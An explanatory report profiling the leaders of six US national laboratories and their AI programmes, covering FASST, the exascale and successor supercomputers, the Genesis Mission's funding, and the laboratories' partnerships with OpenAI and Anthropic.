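# Directors and AI leaders of the US national laboratories in the frontier-AI era

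## Who leads the six laboratories and their AI work

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds 17 national laboratories, whose history goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Six of them matter most to AI: Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Lawrence Livermore in California, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Pacific Northwest in Washington State. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Livermore each have an exascale computer, which performs at least 10^18 high-precision arithmetic operations a second. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia employ the people who design American nuclear weapons, and no AI company has that expertise.

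Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, private companies have built the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models. The laboratories' leaders have responded by arguing that the government should build its own AI capacity, that the laboratories should work closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that weapons experts should test the companies' models for dangerous knowledge. Often the same person holds all three views.

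### Who employs a director

DOE owns the laboratories' land, buildings and computers, but contractors run nearly all of the laboratories. DOE signs a management and operating contract with a university, a non-profit or a company, which hires the staff, including the director. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army and the University of Chicago ran the reactor project that became Argonne.

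A director is therefore not a federal official. The American Institute of Physics profile *Thom Mason* lists the Los Alamos director's status as "Contractor Employee". According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Thomas (Thom) Mason*, he is also president and chief executive of Triad National Security, LLC, the company that holds the contract. Kim Budil has the same double role at Livermore, where the contractor is Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC.

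A laboratory's contractor searches for and appoints the director without a presidential nomination or Senate confirmation, though DOE has a say. When the chair of Livermore's contractor announced Budil's appointment, UC Davis reported that DOE and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE responsible for the nuclear stockpile, had concurred. One effect is continuity in leadership. Paul Kearns has led Argonne since 2017 and Mason has led Los Alamos since 2018, and both kept their posts through two changes of party in the White House.

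DOE influences the laboratories mainly through their contracts. In July 2026 it extended Argonne's contract for five years from 1 October, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. The department also keeps civil servants on site. Its *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Site Office Organization* (2026) shows a federal office, separate from the laboratory's management, with its own manager and divisions for business, operations and projects.

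### What a director can decide

Directors have wide powers within their laboratories. Kearns sets Argonne's strategic vision and policies, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Paul K. Kearns*, and Mason is responsible for all research, weapons work, operations and infrastructure at Los Alamos. But DOE decides which missions a laboratory serves, which laboratory gets a new machine or programme, and whether the contractor keeps its contract. Congress sets the annual funding for DOE's programmes.

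The exception is laboratory-directed research and development. Congress lets each laboratory spend a few per cent of its budget on research of its own choosing, and both Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest have used that money for AI. Prasanna Balaprakash, who ran Oak Ridge's AI Initiative until 2025, describes it on his personal site, *Prasanna Balaprakash*, as an $8 million-a-year program with more than 50 researchers and the laboratory's largest cross-departmental investment of this type. That gives a fair idea of what a director can start alone. An exascale computer costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a director has to persuade DOE and Congress to fund it.

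The directors' public statements should be read with this dependence in mind. In July 2026 Deb Gracio, the director of Pacific Northwest, described the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to speed up American research with AI, as part of a "once-in-a-generation transformation" of science, in remarks that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) published with a list of its Genesis awards. Stephen Streiffer of Oak Ridge spoke about as warmly in *Stephen Streiffer*, his Scientific American interview with Nuwer (2026). Both may well be sincere. But DOE funds their laboratories and chooses their employers, so directors have little room to criticise a departmental programme in public, and their not doing so is weak evidence that they have no criticisms.

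All 17 directors sit on the National Laboratory Directors' Council (2024), which describes itself as self-organised and self-governing. It raises matters of common interest with DOE and gives the Secretary of Energy the directors' consensus views. Kearns has chaired it for two terms. The council's role is advisory, and DOE and Congress retain the power to allocate money.

### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

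NNSA oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The first two design the nuclear explosives inside American warheads, while Sandia engineers most of the other components and makes the whole weapon work as a system. Each year the three directors must give the government their technical judgement of whether the stockpile is safe, secure and effective, a duty no other laboratory director has.

Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest answer to DOE's Office of Science, which pays for basic research and for large shared instruments that outside scientists can book. Argonne has more than 7,000 such users in an average year and nearly 4,000 employees. These laboratories also do secret work. Oak Ridge has a directorate for national security, and Gracio ran the equivalent at Pacific Northwest before becoming its director.

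Classification is the difference that matters most day to day for AI. Most new software and equipment assumes a network connection, which is often forbidden in classified buildings. In a national security talk hosted by OpenAI (*Event Replay*, 2026), Budil said that Livermore buys smart machines and then has to "take all the smart parts out of them that talk", after which staff sometimes cannot get the data off the machine.

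### The roster in December 2026

| Laboratory | Director and start date | Predecessor, if the change came after 2022 began | Head of AI and exact title | Main AI responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Paul Kearns, 2017 (retires 31 March 2027) | No change | Rick Stevens, Associate Laboratory Director, Computing, Environment and Life Sciences | Directs the Transformational AI Models Consortium |
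| Pacific Northwest | Deb Gracio, 1 October 2025 | Steven Ashby | Court Corley, Director, Center for AI, and Chief Scientist for Artificial Intelligence | Leads the laboratory's AI centre; deputy director of the same consortium |
| Oak Ridge | Stephen Streiffer, 16 October 2023 | Thomas Zacharia | No AI programme head identified; the senior executive is Gina Tourassi, Associate Laboratory Director, Computing and Computational Sciences | Leads development of the American Science Cloud |
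| Livermore | Kim Budil, 2 March 2021 | No change | Brian Spears, Director of AI (accounts conflict on whether he still holds the post) | Technical director of the Genesis Mission |
| Sandia | Laura McGill, 2025 | James Peery | No single AI head identified; Kevin Dixon, Director, Applied Information Sciences Center, is the nearest | Leads Sandia's part of the Genesis Mission |
| Los Alamos | Thom Mason, 1 November 2018 | No change | Don Haynes, Senior Director, National Security Artificial Intelligence Office (previously Jason Pruet) | Leads AI strategy for national security and the laboratory's Genesis work |

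The directors come from a small pool. Mason ran Oak Ridge for a decade before Los Alamos, Streiffer spent 24 years at Argonne before Oak Ridge, and Kearns worked at Pacific Northwest before Argonne. Mason and Kearns also held senior jobs at Battelle, the non-profit that operates Pacific Northwest and, with the University of Tennessee, Oak Ridge. McGill is the only one of the six directors who made most of her career in private industry. The laboratories' AI leaders rose through computing, fusion, weapons physics and biosurveillance. Their published biographies list no time at a frontier AI company, and the known moves have been from the laboratories to those companies.

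**Argonne.** Kearns trained as a biologist, earned a doctorate in bionucleonics from Purdue University, and has spent most of his career managing laboratories. He joined Argonne in 2010 as chief operations officer. He became interim director in January 2017 when Peter Littlewood stepped down, and was appointed permanently after advice from a panel of scientists and other leaders, according to the University of Chicago's *Paul K. Kearns appointed director of Argonne National Laboratory*. The university's operating company is now searching internationally for his replacement. It had not named an interim director when Camden (2026) reported his departure in *Paul Kearns to Retire as Director of Argonne National Laboratory*, and no successor was publicly known by early December.

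Stevens has been at Argonne since 1982 and is also a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Rick Stevens*. His title does not mention AI, but his directorate covers computing. He also directs the ModCon consortium, which is meant to turn DOE's scientific data and facilities into what Argonne calls "self-improving AI models". All 17 laboratories take part, along with companies and universities. The Department of Energy (2026) lists Stevens as the consortium's director and Corley, of Pacific Northwest, as his deputy.

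**Pacific Northwest.** Gracio had worked at the laboratory for 35 years when Battelle chose her through a national search, according to Battelle's *Deborah Gracio Selected to Lead Pacific Northwest National Laboratory*. Ashby had said earlier in 2025 that he would step aside. Gracio was previously associate laboratory director for national security, so her background is closer to the weapons directors' than Kearns's or Streiffer's is.

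Corley works on deep learning and built his reputation in data science and biosurveillance, the monitoring of data for signs of disease outbreaks. He co-led an earlier programme at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, funded from its discretionary research budget, that applied deep learning across dozens of projects. The laboratory credits the programme with greatly increasing its AI publications and attracting new AI researchers. His deputy at the Center for AI, Quentin Kreilmann, handles the more administrative work of AI adoption within the laboratory, governance, and dealings with technology suppliers.

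**Oak Ridge.** Streiffer is a materials scientist with a Stanford doctorate. At Argonne he directed the Advanced Photon Source, a very bright X-ray source, and was later deputy director for science and technology. He was interim director of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California when Oak Ridge chose him to replace Zacharia, who had retired after five years in charge, according to Physics World's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory appoints Stephen Streiffer as its next director*. His exact start date comes from the United States Energy Association's biography, *Stephen Streiffer*.

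It is less clear who runs AI at Oak Ridge. Balaprakash was Director of AI Programs from 2023 to 2025. By his own account, he directed the training of a trillion-parameter model on Frontier, the laboratory's exascale computer, and helped launch ModCon. He then left to co-found PrimaLabs, which sells AI systems to businesses. On 10 June 2026 the laboratory advertised for a "Director - Scientific AI R&D", but it has since closed the posting (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Director*, 2026). A jobs site lists what looks like the same vacancy under the title "Director of AI Foundations for Science", a role that sets strategy across AI, supercomputing and discovery. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Leadership Team* lists nobody with either title, but it covers only the top tier of management, and the new director may well rank below that.

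Tourassi is in that top tier and can be treated as Oak Ridge's AI lead for most purposes. Her directorate has more than 500 researchers, runs Frontier and does most of the laboratory's AI work, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Oak Ridge Appoints Gina Tourassi to Associate Laboratory Director Post*. She also leads development of the American Science Cloud, the shared computing and data infrastructure for Genesis, as she discussed in GovCIO Media & Research's *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission*.

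**Livermore.** Budil is the laboratory's 13th director. She studied physics at the University of Illinois at Chicago and earned a doctorate in engineering and applied science at the University of California, Davis. Before becoming director, she ran Livermore's weapons programme, did two tours in Washington and oversaw national laboratories for the University of California. Livermore now has about 9,000 employees and a budget above $3.25 billion a year.

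Spears came to AI through fusion. He was deputy for modelling in the programme that achieved ignition at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser. In 2022 a fusion reaction there released more energy than the laser had delivered to its target, for the first time. His team used AI to predict that ignition would happen. His current title is unclear. In June 2026 OpenAI's event page listed him as Livermore's "Director of AI". But the Krell Institute's *Brian Spears*, a speaker biography from the same year, lists him as technical director of the Genesis Mission and former leader of Livermore's AI strategy, as does Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Brian Spears PhD*. OpenAI most likely used an older biography. Livermore still employs Spears as a senior member of its technical staff. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* names no successor and describes AI work coordinated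 through the lab's Data Science Institute and its AI Innovation Incubator. Spears has led the incubator, which sets up research projects with companies.

**Sandia.** McGill was the laboratory's deputy director for nuclear deterrence, in charge of modernising weapons. Before that, she had a long career in industry, including senior engineering posts at the missile maker Raytheon. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, published a profile titled *Calls AI a “Manhattan Project Moment for Us”*, after her view of the technology.

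Sandia splits its AI leadership. Dixon said the laboratory had invested heavily in AI throughout his 20-plus years there, according to Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Labs is ‘well positioned’ for Trump’s Genesis Mission*. He reports to DOE on Sandia's Genesis work every quarter. His colleague Siva Rajamanickam also has a national role, co-leading the hardware and software infrastructure that links all 17 laboratories, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Siva Rajamanickam PhD*.

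**Los Alamos.** Mason is a condensed matter physicist, educated at Dalhousie and McMaster universities in Canada, who built his reputation on large scientific facilities. He describes AI as "just the natural extension of computing". Haynes, who runs the AI office, is a weapons physicist. He joined Los Alamos in 2003 to work on the design of secondaries, the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon, and later managed the laboratory's programmes at the Nevada test site. He has also chaired the director's "red team" for four years. The team challenges the laboratory's own annual judgement of the stockpile and looks for errors, work unrelated to AI. Mark Chadwick separately heads simulation, computing and theory, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Leadership and Governance*.

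Pruet, who ran the AI office before Haynes, had a more varied career. He led a computational nuclear physics group at Livermore, directed an engineering office at NNSA and headed an intelligence branch that studied foreign weapons programmes, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Jason Pruet*. His view of AI also changed more than Mason's. He had once thought of it as one more valuable tool, but by the time of his March 2025 interview for the laboratory's magazine, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), he expected it to be broadly disruptive and to change how scientists make discoveries.

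Pruet then probably went to OpenAI. Biographical profiles online place him on its Mission Alignment team from 2025, but they appear to be self-published, and the date and terms of the move are poorly documented. The move matters because shortly before it, when Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in January 2025 that it would run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, Pruet was the official it quoted in support. Nothing in the public record suggests that either the job or the agreement influenced the other.

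## The case for government-built AI: FASST, the exascale computers and the Genesis Mission

Before he left Los Alamos, Pruet helped to plan the largest public AI programme that the national laboratories have proposed. The planning grew out of seven "town hall" meetings that Rick Stevens of Argonne and his colleagues held from 2019. More than 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies took part. Six laboratories then wrote a joint report, which Argonne National Laboratory (2023) published. Stevens and Pruet were among its leads, and Brian Spears of Livermore was a key contributor. Sandia's lead was John Feddema, according to *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, a slide deck by Stevens, Carter and colleagues. Kevin Dixon, who runs Sandia's Genesis work today, was not one of the six leads.

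### The argument for public capacity

Stevens made the case in full to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee in September 2023. His written statement, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), addresses the objection that DOE could simply use GPT-4. He agreed that researchers should use commercial systems as much as possible where those were the best tool, but he thought DOE would still need its own models, mainly because of its data. He estimated that DOE held thousands of times more scientific data than companies were using to train the largest models.

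Companies cannot access much of this data, and some of it is classified. Even the three weapons laboratories cannot easily share their data with each other. In 2025 they built a prototype model, Chandler, using federated learning, in which each laboratory trains the model on its own data and passes on what the model has learned without moving the data. Sandia led the work, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025).

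Stevens also argued that DOE needs to know what went into a model before using it for life-critical decisions, and that it needs powerful models inside secure buildings, connected to its robotic laboratories and supercomputers. In a May 2024 slide deck, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, he added that private efforts alone would not meet DOE's scientific and security needs. There is little commercial demand for a model that helps to certify a warhead or tune a particle accelerator. He also wanted the government to have AI expertise independent of the industry it might regulate.

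Another argument is that government machines give outside scientists access to computing that universities cannot afford. Oak Ridge and Argonne award much of the time on their largest machines through open competitions, and they don't charge scientists who publish their results.

The argument from restricted data has held up best, although the volume of data is less impressive than it sounds because raw instrument output must be cleaned and labelled before it can be used for training. Stevens himself warned in 2024 that slow data preparation could hold back the whole effort. In November 2026, Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, said in an interview that a "huge amount of effort" still lay ahead (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The claim that companies would not serve science has held up less well. Their general models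 have become far better at scientific work since 2023, and DOE now gives its researchers access to them.

### FASST and the Senate bill

At the same 2023 hearing, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk told senators that DOE was proposing a programme called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. He said it drew in part on the six laboratories' report, according to Taylor (2023), in *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*. FASST had four parts:

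- preparing scientific data for training
- building computers for AI
- training models on the data
- adapting those models to particular jobs

One declared purpose was to assess AI's security risks.

In his 2024 slides, Stevens called for 1,000 trillion tokens (small units of text or data) of training data over five years. Meta had trained Llama 3, then a leading open model, on about 15 trillion. Particle accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and reactors would each supply 100 trillion, and computer science only 3 trillion. DOE would train three specialised models in fiscal year 2026 and 12 in 2030, and would need about 2,000 full-time staff. Its computing for AI would grow from 20 to 1,000 "AI exaflops" over the same period. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, but Stevens did not specify the precision.

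In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a bill to authorise FASST. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) allowed $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. It required at least 500 new researchers and at least eight AI centres at national laboratories, each with $30 million or more a year. Manchin said the country had to act "before our adversaries do", according to Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024). A House bill would also have authorised FASST. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm promoted it as "a national capability in AI" in FedScoop's *Energy highlights roadmap for FASST AI program*, and Spears presented it to fusion scientists.

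Neither bill became law. The Senate committee approved its version on 19 November 2024, two weeks after an election that changed control of the White House and the Senate. AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* lists no later action. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025, and Manchin retired at the same time. The sponsors most likely ran out of time, though the price cannot have helped. Passage would not have guaranteed the money, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to appropriate the funds separately.

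Some specialists who wanted DOE to invest in AI doubted that the department could lead. Glenn Lockwood, who works on supercomputers, wrote that DOE used to "lay the tracks" for important technologies but now had to jump on a train that was already moving. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt* (2024), he described an AI industry that was not waiting for government direction.

### What the exascale computers can do for AI

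The laboratories' claim to a leading role rests largely on three supercomputers. The speeds below come from the benchmarks used for the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

| Machine | Laboratory and users | Opened | Main processors | Measured speed, 64-bit | Measured speed, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge; open science | First ran at exascale in May 2022; full user access in 2023 | About 37,900 AMD MI250X | 1.35 exaflops | 11.4 exaflops |
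| Aurora | Argonne; open science | January 2025 | 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max | 1.01 exaflops | 11.6 exaflops |
| El Capitan | Livermore; classified work for the three weapons laboratories | January 2025 | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 1.81 exaflops | 16.7 exaflops |

These computers are called "exascale" because of their speeds in the 64-bit column, which are a poor guide to how fast they can train AI. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of a reactor or a warhead need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training a language model involves a huge number of small, noisy adjustments, so a little more rounding error does no harm. Companies therefore train with 16-bit or smaller numbers, which take less memory and let a chip do far more operations a second.

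Chips calculate faster at 16 bits than at 64, but how much faster depends on the chip. An MI300A in El Capitan can do about 123 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and 980 trillion at 16 bits, eight times as many. An Nvidia Blackwell chip, designed mainly for AI, can do about 40 trillion at 64 bits and 2,500 trillion at 16 bits, more than 60 times as many. A company could buy enough Blackwells to train a frontier model and still have an unremarkable 64-bit score.

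El Capitan's theoretical peak at 16 bits is about 44 exaflops. In October 2025 Amazon opened a cluster for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 667 trillion operations a second. Together they reach about 330 exaflops, more than seven times El Capitan's peak. The Amazon chips are not built for 64-bit arithmetic, so the cluster would not count as an exascale computer. The cluster is also a year old, and companies have built more since.

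The laboratories have done only modest training on these machines by comparison. In 2023 an Oak Ridge team including Prasanna Balaprakash tested a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's processors to measure how efficiently the machine could train at that size. The team did not produce a finished model. The test run reached about 32 per cent of the processors' peak speed. At that efficiency, all of Frontier would need roughly 250 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report a training run. The Amazon cluster would need about 11 days.

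Researchers have trained smaller models on Frontier to completion. A group led from the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen used it to train a 3.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 billion tokens, around a twentieth of the number used for Llama 3. At Argonne, Stevens's AuroraGPT project had eight working groups by 2024, covering work from data preparation to evaluation.

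No laboratory could give a whole exascale machine to one model for most of a year, because hundreds of other research teams are waiting for time on it. Stevens asked for separate AI computers partly to avoid "cannibalizing" the existing ones. This competition for computer time is the best technical argument for FASST. It also means that owning Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan did not by itself put DOE near the frontier of AI.

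### The successor machines

DOE has since moved towards machines built for AI. In October 2025 it announced six at three of the laboratories:

- **Los Alamos:** Mission, for classified weapons work from 2027, and Vision, for unclassified science. Both use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and HPE builds them.
- **Argonne:** Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000.
- **Oak Ridge:** Lux, an AI cluster due in early 2026, and Discovery, the successor to Frontier, due for delivery in 2028. Both use AMD chips.

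DOE and Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflops of AI performance for Equinox and Solstice together, counting 4-bit arithmetic under favourable conditions. That seems to be more than double Stevens's target for 2030. But at 16 bits the two machines would reach about 275 exaflops, which is still six times El Capitan's peak.

"Government-built" also describes the new machines less accurately than the old ones. Under the terms announced for Lux and Discovery, companies supply the computers and much of the capital, and DOE hosts them. DOE has to share the computing power with the companies, but it gets large AI computers sooner than Congress would probably have paid for them.

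Gil said in June 2026 that DOE needed AI supercomputers that "complement" its high-precision simulation systems rather than replace them, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). He has good reason to keep the simulation systems, since a chip with weak 64-bit performance is less useful to a weapons physicist.

### How the Genesis Mission works

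President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Its centrepiece, the American Science and Security Platform, is meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, data, AI models and experimental equipment.

The order gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computing resources, and 120 days to identify a first set of data and models. He had 240 days to review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

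Gil described to Congress how parts of the Genesis Mission already worked. A scientist asks a question, and the software books time on a supercomputer, waits for the results and analyses them. It then starts a physical experiment, whose results feed into the next round. Gil said some of the models will have openly available parameters and others will be classified (FedScoop, *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*).

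The laboratories do much of this work, but their directors did not design the programme and do not run it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Gil, who had spent more than two decades at IBM, in charge. Gil meets all 17 directors weekly to discuss progress. When he testified in December 2025, the directors sat in the audience behind him. Their formal contribution to the launch was an endorsement by John Wagner, then chair of the directors' council, who said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025) that Genesis "unlocks the full potential" of the laboratories.

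Directors can still decide which of their people work on Genesis and which proposals their laboratories put forward. Their senior staff have more direct influence, since Spears, Stevens and Tourassi all hold leading posts in the mission.

### Following the money

The executive order committed no funding. DOE announced the first $320 million in December 2025, mostly for national laboratories. Argonne received $30 million for Stevens's model consortium, and four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud. Part of this first round was existing AI work under a new name. DOE had first opened some of the awards to applicants in 2024, before Genesis existed (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

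In March 2026 DOE invited applications for a further $293 million. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the response was about two and a half times that of the department's next largest call. In July DOE selected 278 projects. The largest was a three-year, $60 million effort on nuclear energy. Universities led 168 of the 278 and national laboratories led 87, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13. In October DOE added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, and put the first-year total at 297 projects.

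Wilkinson gives much larger figures, saying that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies have committed $2.5 billion. The companies' share includes computing time, access to models and tokens, so DOE cannot treat it as a cash budget.

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, roughly a fifth of what the FASST bill would have authorised each year. Congress had not passed a final budget by early December, and DOE was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

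The main complaint about Genesis is that its money comes from other research. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, welcomed the programme in December 2025 but pointed out that the administration had proposed a 7 per cent cut to DOE's Office of Science and had cancelled billions of dollars in grants. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, argued that Genesis could not substitute for the work of other agencies. By autumn 2026 there were also reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

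Gil disputed those reports in a November interview with Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Three days later, Wilkinson quoted him as saying that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress. He wants new appropriations and a law making Genesis permanent.

Some of the money was new, since a July 2025 budget law gave DOE $150 million for scientific AI models and NNSA $115 million for AI. Together these total $265 million, less than the December 2025 announcement alone, so at least $55 million of the first round came from other funds. This does not prove that money was diverted, because DOE had already planned to spend some of those other funds on AI. But when a department's budget is flat and one programme grows quickly, others usually shrink. Comparing grants by field before and after Genesis would settle the question better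 than either side's statements.

### How much of FASST survives

All four parts of FASST (data, models, computers and applications) reappear in Genesis. Gil calls data "the heart of the equation", Stevens's consortium is building scientific models, DOE is acquiring AI computers, and the 297 projects are largely applications. Several of the same people are in charge. Although the two programmes came under presidents of different parties, in technical terms Genesis is recognisably the programme the laboratories had been planning since 2019.

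The subject matter has shifted since 2024, when Stevens's list of models included ones for clean energy, climate and environmental science, and carbon management. One stated aim of Genesis is "energy dominance", and its launch announcement named nuclear power, fusion and the electricity grid.

The bigger losses are legal and financial. FASST's backers wanted a law authorising five years of funding, whereas a later president could cancel Genesis by signing an order. Gil still lists frontier models tailored to science among the mission's goals, but the $30 million for Stevens's consortium is far less than a company spends on training one leading model. In practice, Genesis researchers will depend heavily on models from industry.

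Los Alamos has asked for more than that in *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, an undated one-page appeal from its government affairs office. The appeal does not mention Genesis and may predate it. It calls for "frontier-class AI models" built on the laboratory's own experimental data, including results from weapons tests. This is the clearest example of the argument from restricted data, because the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and no company could reproduce those measurements. The appeal also requests "sustained investment" in Los Alamos and lists the laboratory's strengths, starting with Venado, the supercomputer that runs OpenAI's models. It gives no cost, model size or date. Test data could make a model uniquely good at weapons physics, but a model would need far more than that to be frontier-class in general,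 and the laboratory would probably have to start from one that a company had already trained.

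## The case for working with OpenAI and Anthropic

Kim Budil of Livermore and Thom Mason of Los Alamos take it as given that private companies now lead in AI. They want the companies' newest models inside their laboratories, and Budil also wants scientists to move back and forth between the laboratories and the companies.

### What the directors argue

The two directors set out this view most fully in June 2026, in a conversation that OpenAI hosted. Brian Spears and Don Haynes asked the questions. OpenAI was also a supplier, so the directors were unlikely to criticise it there. The published transcript often confuses the speakers, but one question, addressed to Budil by name, was about the "AI overhang" (the gap between what AI can already do and what institutions have adopted) and what happens when private companies hold the technology.

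Budil replied that the laboratories normally either buy from industry or hand over technology they have invented, but the frontier companies fit neither pattern. "The relationship with the Frontier labs is more like an academic partnership," she said, because the companies work at the edge of a new field and her best researchers want to take part. She complained that laboratory staff spend their time worrying about conflicts of interest and whether every company gets an equal chance, a model she called "just dumb in this environment". She would rather ask what each side gains, and have company researchers work at Livermore while Livermore's people work on shared problems inside the companies.

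The comparison with universities is limited, because a university does not sell Livermore software for its entire staff. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public by August 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The rules that Budil dislikes exist partly to stop a public laboratory from favouring one supplier, and they matter more when the laboratories also help the government judge whether those suppliers' models are dangerous.

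The staff exchange has also been lopsided so far. Budil pointed out a "Jason" in the audience, almost certainly Jason Pruet, who had left the laboratories for the private sector. She welcomed such moves but said she needed people to stay at Livermore and still work with the newest tools, though she did not say how she would keep them.

One speaker, whom the transcript does not reliably identify, said that after the Second World War the government had developed nuclear energy, radar and computing, and had to work out how companies could use them. That took new institutions, including the National Science Foundation and the national laboratories themselves, as well as export controls and licensing rules. The speaker said the government now faces the "inverse problem" of how to benefit from technology that companies have developed with their own money, and doubted that the country had as much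 time to solve it.

Mason said the laboratories bring expertise. He said the tools were extremely useful to people who know what they are doing, and that the laboratories have such people in many fields. The speakers also described URSA, a Los Alamos system of AI agents for scientific work, using the example of improving the design of an explosive charge. URSA surveys the literature, proposes designs, and tests them with fast approximate simulations, which rely on a neural network trained on the laboratory's physics codes. It uses the results to look for charges whose jets penetrate further. A company could supply the language model for such a system, but it would not have the physics codes or the staff to check the answers.

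Mason also seems to have been the speaker who explained where partnership would help least, since the speaker credited a point to "Kim". For finance, personnel and maintenance, he expected the laboratories to buy what companies sell to everyone. He thought scientists would adopt new tools as fast as managers let them. He considered weapons work harder because of secrecy, justified caution and the lack of a commercial market. This is close to Rick Stevens's argument for government-built models, and it limits the case for partnership in the area where the weapons laboratories are most distinctive.

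### OpenAI's models on Venado

The most ambitious agreement, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January 2025, was to install OpenAI's latest o-series models on the Venado supercomputer. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. After installing them, the laboratory would move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

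The agreement was unusual because it moved the model to a classified network. ChatGPT ordinarily sends each question to computers outside the laboratory, so it can't be used for questions containing secrets. Running a copy of the model inside the classified network avoids this problem. Mason said OpenAI's models would help the laboratory protect national security "more successfully" and advance its science.

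The two organisations had already worked together on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of o1, an earlier OpenAI model. Los Alamos National Laboratory also said that the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including designing materials and developing quantum algorithms.

Under the agreement, OpenAI supplied the models, and Los Alamos supplied the computer, the secure site and the users. OpenAI gained a prestigious customer and a foothold in classified computing, and may also have received expert feedback or payment. The announcement contains no price, end date or schedule for replacing the models with newer ones. It also leaves open whether the laboratories may train the models further on their own data, which would matter a great deal for weapons work. Most of what the models have done on Venado since then will be secret, so outsiders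 have little basis for judging whether the agreement has been worthwhile.

### The AI Jam Session and Claude at Livermore

A month later the companies got a much broader look at how scientists use their models. On 28 February 2025 more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories, including Argonne, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, took part in the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". OpenAI provided its reasoning models and Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest. The scientists tried the models on problems from their own fields, using them for tasks such as searching the literature, planning experiments and writing code. They judged the answers and gave the companies feedback.

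The scientists got a day with the newest models, and the companies got the opinions of a thousand specialists, which would be expensive to buy. The event was less useful as a measurement. Each scientist set a different problem and graded the answer, so scores would be hard to compare between sites. The format also had no group working without AI, so it could not show whether the models saved anyone time.

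Livermore went further in July 2025, when it extended Claude from part of the laboratory to all of it. About 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff would have access for work including nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists*. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* also reported that employees would use the enterprise version of the chatbot. Greg Herweg, Livermore's chief technology officer, said the expansion showed how frontier AI could "amplify the capabilities" of the laboratory's researchers, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*.

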